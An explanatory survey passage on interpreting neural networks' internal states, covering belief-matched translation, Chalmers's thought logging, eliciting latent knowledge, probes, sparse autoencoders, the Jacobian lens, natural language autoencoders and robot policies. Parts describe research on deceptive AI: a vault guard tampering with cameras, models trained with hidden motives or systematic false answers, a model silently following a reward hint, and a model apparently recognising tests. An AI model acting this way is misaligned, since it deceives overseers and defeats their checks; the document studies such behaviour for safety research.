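Andreas and colleagues also considered judging a translation by what it makes the listener do. In their example, one language names each of three shapes, while another describes them only as having "few" or "many" sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. For a large hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. The researchers chose to judge translations by the accuracy of the listener's beliefs because they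 wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

With this choice, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and *q* is at most *D*, a rational listener who hears the translation receives on average at most √(2*D*) less reward than one who understands the original. Translation can change the expected reward of any action by at most √(*D*/2). The loss can be twice as large because translation can make the best action look worse than it is and another action look better. The bound is loose for rough translations. At a distance of 0.10 it allows a loss of 0.45, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a distance below 0.005.

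The hardest test was a driving game in which two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. Pairs of people played nearly 400 games, and their messages supplied the phrases. The researchers then measured how often a listener could tell from a translated message which of two situations the sender was in:

| Sender and listener | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Two networks, no translation | 85% |
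| Two people, no translation | 77% |
| Person to network, matching beliefs | 61% |
| Network to person, matching beliefs | 57% |
| Either direction, random phrase | 50% |
| Either direction, conventional method | 45% |

Translation by matching beliefs did better than the alternatives but lost most of the information. The listener standing in for a person was also a statistical model, whose judgements matched real people's 77% of the time in this game. When a network drove using translated messages from recorded human games, the average reward was 1.54 with matched beliefs and 1.49 with the conventional method. Two networks that shared a language averaged 1.93. The network completed 67% of games with either translation method. Results were better in simpler games about colours and birds.

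### Beliefs, goals and commands

Matching beliefs identifies the situations in which a pattern appears, but not what the pattern does. If the network contained a second pattern that appeared in the same situations but had no effect on the wheels, that second pattern would get the same translation.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people need to know a system's propositional attitudes to understand it. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "someone is in the doorway", with a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. A credence is also a propositional attitude, with a number for the degree of belief.

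Much research on neural networks tries to identify which concepts are active. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because it determines neither the proposition a system represents nor the system's attitude toward it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal, and anyone responsible for the system needs to know which.

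Suppose the engineers find that the concepts "person" and "doorway" are active as the robot slows. The robot may believe that a person is in the doorway, or its goal may be to meet a person there and hand over the parcel. The engineers could tell which by showing the robot that the doorway is empty. A belief should disappear and the robot should speed up, while a goal should persist and the robot should wait or look elsewhere.

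This test draws on the two main principles that Chalmers finds in philosophical theories of mental content. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the second is that it represents what it is used for. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open. Theories therefore increasingly combine the two.

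Chalmers proposes a challenge that he calls thought logging: to build a program that takes the full computational state of a system and lists its propositional attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program whose log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the doorway might contain:

- Goal: the parcel is in the mailroom.
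- Judgement (credence 0.6): someone is behind the door.
- Goal: I do not hit anyone.
- Action: I slow down.

The log cannot be complete, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes countless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests restricting it to attitudes that are active at the time or especially important. He would also like it to link each attitude to the earlier ones that support it, like the pedigrees McCarthy wanted for a robot's beliefs. No existing method produces such a log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

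Chalmers argues that if machines have no minds, and therefore no beliefs or goals, the log can still use looser versions of these terms, in which even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a target. He accepts that the computational facts may be enough to predict everything the system will do, but argues that people could not follow such an account and that it would not explain why the system acted.

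The content of a state may also depend on the system's surroundings. If the engineers move the network to a warehouse where only carts come through the doors, they have to decide whether the pattern still means "person". Chalmers suggests using a description that fits either way, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the network's pattern, that might be "something that comes through doors".

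This standard is harder to apply to a network that does not separate beliefs from goals. Training a policy to produce movements may create a single state that both responds to people and slows the wheels. "Someone may be there" and "slow down" would then fit that state equally well, and a log that listed a belief and a goal separately would describe a division the network does not have. Chalmers allows for such cases, since he expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories where necessary.

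### What the robot knows and what an observer would conclude

A log could have the right form and still be wrong without anyone noticing if the logging program's trainers could check it only against what people can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with a thought experiment about a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that the video looks good while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

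The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

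At the doorway, suppose the robot also has a microphone, and the engineers train a reporter to answer "Is someone behind the door?". They choose cases in which the door has a window and the camera settles the matter:

| Case | What the camera shows | What the network has registered | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A person | A person | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Nobody | Nobody | No | No |
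| Later, after someone covers the window | Nobody | Footsteps | Yes | No |

The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, score the same throughout training, so the scores are no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. It also meets the standard for rationalization, which requires only saying what a person would say.

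Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define the honest answer as the value that is most probable according to the system's own model, given what it observes. So an honest answer can be false, for example if the footsteps were a recording. It also omits the system's credence, since "yes" is the honest answer at both 0.6 and 0.99.

Giving people the same sensor data as the robot may not solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator both its camera images and its laser measurements. The operator cannot read the laser measurements, so the drone may still have a much better estimate of an object's shape and distance.

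### Telling the two reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. One proposal was to have a person secretly plan the tampering and supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands. Using AI assistants to improve people's understanding raises this limit but does not remove it.

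They then considered penalties that depend on how a reporter works as well as on its answers:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs definitions of a few human concepts, not a whole model of human reasoning | In a very large predictor, even one human concept may need a long definition |
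| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Imitating human reasoning may be quick on the training questions |
| Relying on late stages of the prediction | It can read off the theft before the predictor has worked out the video | Once the camera is disabled, it is already settled what people will believe |

None of these penalties guarantees that training will produce the direct translator, although Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in the penalty on computing time. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found a single plausible way it could fail. The rejected methods might still work on many real networks.

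Later proposals met similar difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses contest entries that depended on whether other programs could adapt a reporter to new tasks, such as predicting how unsure people are. A human simulator would presumably be useful for that, but training could produce one scrambled so that no other program could reuse its workings.

Friedl and colleagues considered the case where the people who judge the answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. They proved that a training method that treats all equally capable systems alike may then produce the human simulator. They also proved that if the judges make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be a human simulator. The first result shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is.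 It also doesn't rule out methods that use a network's activations as well as its answers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested such a method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For sums, the error was to accept a result whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, only on easy "Alice" questions and applied them to hard "Bob" questions. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful answers. The activations therefore still contained information about the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

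This is encouraging, but the researchers created the errors by making small changes to models that already had the relevant knowledge. A reporter that has learned from the start to say what people would conclude might not have a separate "Alice" state to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a public test built from models that use a fact in their replies but deny knowing it.

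In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) described the judge to the model during training. A small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, but training also rewarded it, to varying degrees, for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt specified how easily the judge could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the judge could not be swayed at all, a level it had never seen. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The result was unstable, because three of the nine training runs failed to remove the habit of agreeing. People also know the answers to one-digit addition problems, so the experiment does not test whether the method works for facts that only the machine has registered.

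### States with no human translation

Every standard so far works only if a suitable sentence exists, and some learned states may not have one. For example, the network might contain a map of the doorway that records how risky each of 2,500 points is at the robot's current speed. The sentence "It is riskier near the left side" would be true but leave out nearly everything in the map.

In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske used a cup of coffee to illustrate a related distinction. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" conveys that fact and nothing more specific about the coffee. A photograph can't convey the same fact without also conveying others, such as how much coffee there is and how dark it is. Dretske called the sentence's form digital and the photograph's form analog, and argued that turning perception into belief means discarding information. On this view, any short sentence about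 the robot's map conveys only some of the information in it.

One reply is that a translation need not be a sentence. Chalmers counts map-like states as attitudes in a broad sense, because they can represent things accurately or inaccurately. A log could record them as spatial structures or in a new notation. For example, the engineers could print the doorway map in colour, and a porter would understand it at a glance.

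The more serious problem is a network that represents the world using different concepts from the ones people use. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. Their simpler examples include a machine that represents atoms but not objects, and one that predicts society from principles that don't involve individual people. They worry most about networks whose internal states are too messy to count as abstractions of any kind.

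A reporter may be able to answer people's questions honestly even if most of the predictor's state remains untranslated. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that records only what is at each point in space. It has no entry for the diamond's location, but a program can find the diamond by checking each point. Similarly, "someone is in the doorway" might be a calculation over thousands of activations, none of which has an English name. This is why Christiano and colleagues limit the vault problem to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

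Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players lack. They extracted patterns from its activations and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards found its preferred moves more often in new positions of the same kind. The sample was small, and choosing the right move does not prove that a player learned the same concept. But the experiment suggests that people can learn something from examples even when nobody has a word for it.

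John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and machines develop new words for such concepts. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it. In one demonstration, the new word let users control the length of the model's replies.

The engineers could likewise invent a word for the doorway pattern and have the robot say it whenever the pattern appears. The word would be accurate by definition, but a porter would learn nothing from it at first. After watching enough doorways, the porter might know what to expect on hearing it, though they could still be wrong about new cases, such as the first cart to come through the door.

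## Methods that turn a network's internal state into text

The simplest way to get a statement out of a network is to choose the statement in advance and train a small program to judge from the network's activations whether it is true. More ambitious methods let a program find patterns or write the description without being told what to look for, but they are harder to check.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

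$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant. A positive score means "true". To train the probe, engineers record activations in many situations, label each one with the correct answer, and adjust *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels, leaving the network unchanged. They then test the probe on situations not used in training.

In the invented two-number layer from the first section, the activations were (3, 1) or (1, 3) when the door was open, and (2, 0) or (0, 2) when it was shut. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −3 gives +1 for both open-door activations and −1 for both shut-door ones.

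Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA picked up a black bowl and put it on a plate in ten simulated tasks, which differed in where the bowl started. The researchers recorded five successful runs of each task. At every step, their programs read the simulator's state and marked as true or false 224 statements about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the action, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate). For each of OpenVLA's 33 sets of activations, the researchers trained one probe on the object statements and another on the action statements.

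Accuracy on runs left out of training was above 0.90 in most layers for both kinds of statement. The researchers did not find the pattern they had expected, in which object statements would be readable in the early layers and action statements in the later ones.

They then connected the best layers to DIARC, a robot architecture that reasons with symbols. The user picks a command, OpenVLA moves the arm, and at each step the probes turn the activations into statements that DIARC adds to its beliefs. DIARC can use these statements to track progress or detect a contradiction, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in a drawer, but OpenVLA does not receive them. The robot now has statements about its own condition that a program can reason with, as McCarthy wanted.

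The accuracy figures can be misleading because Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the frames, but did not balance true and false cases for the rest. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time.

The researchers' program also generated the label should-move-towards(plate), by working out what a successful robot should do next. A probe could predict this label from the fact that the bowl is in the gripper, even if the network had nothing like a goal, so the result does not show which of Chalmers's attitudes the network has. Every recorded run succeeded, so the data include no case where the robot was about to do something other than what it should.

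An accurate probe shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To find out whether the information affects the robot, somebody has to change it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this by running probes in reverse. If a probe's estimate is below a chosen minimum, they add the smallest change to the activation that raises the estimate to that minimum:

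$$u = (\text{minimum} - \text{estimate})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

For a shut door in a bright corridor, the activation is (2, 0) and the score is −1. To raise the score to 1, the formula adds 2 × (1, 1)/2, or (1, 1). The result, (3, 1), is the activation for an open door in a bright corridor, so the information about the light stays the same.

Buurmeijer and colleagues found that probes could recover information about the robot's state and actions from four models, and usually did better on the state. They then edited the activations of one model, π0.5, in a simulator and on a physical robot. With the edits, the robot stayed within chosen limits more often and still did its tasks, and computing time rose by about 1%. This is stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone, because editing activations along the direction that predicts a quantity also changes that quantity.

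### Sparse autoencoders and movement events

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of just a few of them:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

The *d*ᵢ are the features and *z*ᵢ is how active each one is. Training minimises the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.

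Three features are enough to describe the two-number layer: (2, 0) for a bright corridor, (0, 2) for a dark one and (1, 1) for an open door. An open door in a bright corridor is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). Each situation uses at most two features, although there are more features than numbers in the layer.

Somebody still has to name the features, and a robot policy outputs no words to name them by. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* therefore ties features to events in the movement:

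1. A program reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few points, so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. There were about four to seven points per run.
2. It groups similar moments from different runs by camera image, hand position, gripper state and time. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model labels each group with a short phrase and a phase such as approach, contact or release.
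3. It scores every feature by whether its activity spikes, switches on or switches off at these moments.
4. The researchers set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and run the robot.

In OpenVLA, this reduced the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Zeroing features that were highly active throughout the task reduced it only to 63.5%, and with random features zeroed it was 68.7%. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the overall level of activity.

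The other model, π0.5, behaved quite differently. Zeroing one feature had little effect in the part that processes images and words, but in the part that produces movements, zeroing a top-ranked feature usually reduced success from 96% to nearly zero, whichever ranking it came from.

A feature may not mean "release" even if removing it makes the task fail. The researchers found that removing features selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that the robot needs many of these features for any manipulation. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what individual features mean, because the phrases describe the events rather than the features themselves.

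Turning a feature up was more informative in one case. When the researchers multiplied a randomly chosen feature's activity by 1.5, π0.5 lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still completed all 30 trials. An engineer could accurately report that strengthening this feature makes the arm lift higher, even without knowing what the feature normally responds to.

The study also found that judging these methods by how accurately they rebuild an activation can be misleading. At one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the variance, yet when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the robot failed every run. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors accumulate. Most failed runs ended with the arm almost motionless.

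### Reading a layer through the model's vocabulary

A language model has a built-in translator at its far end, where it converts its last activation into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The notation in *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the methods described here, is

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$$

where *h*_L is the last activation, "norm" rescales it, and *W*_U is the table that turns it into word scores. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies this last step to an earlier activation *h*ₗ. The result is a list of the words that the model would favour if it stopped there.

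This assumes that the earlier layer arranges its information in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for differences between layers:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The Jacobian *J*ₗ is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when each number in layer ℓ changes slightly, averaged over many inputs. Suppose the last step uses the first number for "open" and the second for "shut", but an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. If the earlier layer contains (0, 2), the logit lens gives "shut". Multiplying by the Jacobian swaps the numbers to (2, 0), so the Jacobian lens gives "open".

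Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens reveals a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts the model is reasoning with. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model can answer correctly without writing "spider", although it presumably needs that concept to reach the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of states the J-space and compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the idea by contrasting the brain's adjustments to posture, which people do not notice, with a plan to go shopping, which they can describe and reason about. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache find several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace.

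*J-Space* describes a model that seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish through two routes. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes the fact available for reports and flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues' intervention disrupted only the second route. If this is right, the lens captures what a model can report but misses some of what drives its output. A robot could have the same division, with one route that lets it report "person" and another that runs from the camera to the brakes.

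The evidence that the lens is useful is stronger than the evidence for the workspace interpretation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, concludes that the lens finds something significant whether or not the workspace analogy holds, and warns against relying too heavily on interpretations made after the results are known. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

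Both lenses need an output vocabulary, so neither works directly on a network that outputs only movements. However, researchers have applied the Jacobian lens to a robot model that outputs written plans as well as movements.

### Natural language autoencoders

A lens produces single words, with nothing to connect them. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that produces whole paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

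- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the model, inside a prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages.
- The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. It is a copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from.

The researchers train the two together to minimise the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

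$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)$$

*V* is the verbalizer, *z* the description it writes and *R* the reconstructor. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

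This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guessed what a model would be attending to at the end of each. Training both copies on these guesses raised the fraction of variance recovered to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could use and penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished systems recovered 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

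In the best-known test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written any of the next, the verbalizer's description already contained the word "rabbit" several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

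$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)\rVert}$$

α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change.

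The method has also led to unplanned discoveries. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions and in less than 3% when it didn't.

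All these tests used language models. A robot network that outputs only movements cannot write the description, so engineers would probably have to build the verbalizer from the language model that the robot network was based on.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For the couplet, the verbalizer's output included an invented line about wearing a white jacket. In a larger check on Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes, and trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

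### Identifying a state without explaining it

A reader can check a description's claims about the input text against that text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the reconstruction score does not test these claims at all, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

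Suppose a verbalizer for the delivery robot produces the description "The robot is two metres from the mailroom doorway, and it is slowing down in case someone comes out." The reconstructor may use only the first half. If so, deleting the second half, or changing the reason it gives to "to save the battery", would not change the score. If the second half does affect the rebuilt activation, it improves the score when it brings that activation closer to the original, and a false clause can do this as well as a true one.

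When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Šekrst and Geld compare two ways of describing the middle step, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got there.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how far the score and the truth can separate. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start:

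| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text the model had read. By the end of training, the two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second system's claims were false. Training also made the ordinary system's claims less accurate while improving its reconstructions.

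One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. False claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to use.

Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. In a separate run, the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, and it disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. The model was small, and even with the ordinary warm start its descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over. But the Opus system, despite its more accurate descriptions, had a lower reconstruction score (0.61) than either of the small model's systems.

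### Checking the descriptions from outside

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and test each one by another method, rather than treating a good score as proof. The rhyme edit is one such test. In another, they gave Opus 4.6 a note that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The rhyme edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely, but "penalty" is not a number, so this edit must have affected something earlier in the choice.

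Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment connects the state to the choice, but they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, since the same edit could affect all of these in the same way.

Some claims in these descriptions can't be checked against an independent record. In safety tests, the descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude thought it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test". Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that registers artificial wording would change in the same way.

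Even if the descriptions track a belief, they do not measure how confident the model is in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident that it is being tested, and they recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If the model chose wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A second model then had to determine whether it had, using only the text description of Qwen3-8B's internal state.

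Performance on this test improved early in training but stalled, and better training methods did not help. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious limit, because an explanation such as "I slowed down because someone might come out" implies that the robot would have kept its speed if nobody could have come out.

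Two changes to the training had clearer results. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague. Training for longer did not always help, because the descriptions became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model was using, even as the reconstruction score continued to rise. The reward for true claims covers only those that somebody can check against the text, so it does not resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection about the model's reasons.

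They propose editing the explanatory part of a description and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the score gives that part no support, and engineers should mark it as unverified. If it does, engineers can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the network's activation and observe how the network's behavior changes. For the delivery robot, they would change "someone may come out" to "nobody can come out". If the robot then kept its speed at the doorway, that would support the explanation, since the robot might have slowed down anyway.

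### Instructions that a probe can read and the robot ignores

Robot policies supply the clearest evidence that a state can be easy to read and have little effect. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on tasks in which a robot has to pick up a named object. Two were vision-language-action models, and two were "world-action models", which also learn to predict what the camera will show. With the usual instructions in simulation, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time. The researchers then kept the scene the same and named a different object, which was also visible and within reach:

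| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 nonetheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The probes read activations at the positions of the instruction's words, where the name would be expected to remain. The result rules out the explanation that the networks lost the name at the input, but it does not show that the name reached the part of each network that produces movements.

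The policies still responded to language to some extent. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on these tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Changing the object named in the instruction also changed the movements that the researchers read out from intermediate layers, though not necessarily toward the new object.

The training data probably explain this. If a scene with tomato sauce in a certain place always comes with the instruction to pick up the tomato sauce, the network can predict the right movement from the image alone. Training doesn't correct a network that ignores the noun, because ignoring it causes no errors. In another set of tasks, the same scene comes with different goals, so the network needs the words to tell them apart. On those tasks, a random sentence reduced π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%.

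Jiang and colleagues also found that, before training on these tasks, π0.5's activations for the instruction clustered by the object it named. After training, the activations in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. By one measure of influence, the instruction's words contributed about a quarter of the input to the part of π0.5 that produces movement in simulation, and about a tenth on the physical robot. In one example, the instruction named barbecue sauce, but the network's attention from that word went to the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. The researchers do not claim that any of this caused the failure.

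The two-number layer shows how a probe can read information that the later layers don't use. Suppose those layers set the robot's speed only from the difference between the numbers, which tracks the light. A probe can still read the door perfectly from the sum. Adding (1, 1) to the activation changes the probe's answer from "shut" to "open" but leaves the difference, and therefore the speed, unchanged. In general, if a probe reads *w* · *h* and the next step uses only *v* · *h*, an edit along *w* has no effect on that step whenever *w* · *v* = 0. The probe's accuracy depends on *w* and provides no information about *v*.

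In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching to measure the effect of language more directly. They ran the network once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. They then repeated the altered run with one layer's activation copied from the correct run, and measured how much the predicted movement improved. A large improvement means that layer carries information about the instruction that the movement depends on.

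They studied the same two vision-language-action models, using recorded demonstrations. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". The models reacted much less to a rephrased instruction, as a user would want. But they also reacted much less when the instruction named an object that was not there, although a robot ought to stop or ask in that case.

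In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the activations had one of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. So the size of a change in the activations is also a poor guide to how much it affects the movement.

This matters for any system that passes a probe's output to a program that reasons about the robot, as Lu and colleagues' system does. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to take every parcel from a certain shelf to room 12, and somebody tells it to take one to room 14. A probe trained on the words of the instruction would add "the destination is room 14" to the robot's beliefs, and a porter who asked where the robot was going would be told room 14 while it drove to room 12. To catch the mistake, the engineers would have to train the probe on where the robot went, including runs in which it didn't follow the instruction.

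## Robots that write out their reasons before acting

Before each movement, some vision-language-action models write a few sentences describing the scene, the plan and where the hand should go next. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, without a probe. The model then takes the text as input, along with the camera images and the instruction, when it computes the movement. If somebody sent the delivery robot to room 14 and it wrote "take the parcel to room 12", a porter could spot the mistake before the robot set off, and perhaps correct the text. Spotting the mistake is useful only if the text predicts the movement, and correcting it works only if the text also causes the movement.

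### Training a policy to write first

An ordinary vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations in which a person operates the robot by remote control. The training data contain the camera image, the instruction and the movement for each moment. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) inserted text before the movement. They built on OpenVLA, which already output each movement as seven tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The model could therefore learn to produce the text and the movement as one sequence.

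The model always restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current step, and gives a simple command such as "move left". It then writes the gripper's position in the image and the coordinates of a box around each object. The model has to use the image to write these positions, whereas it could write a plausible plan from the instruction alone.

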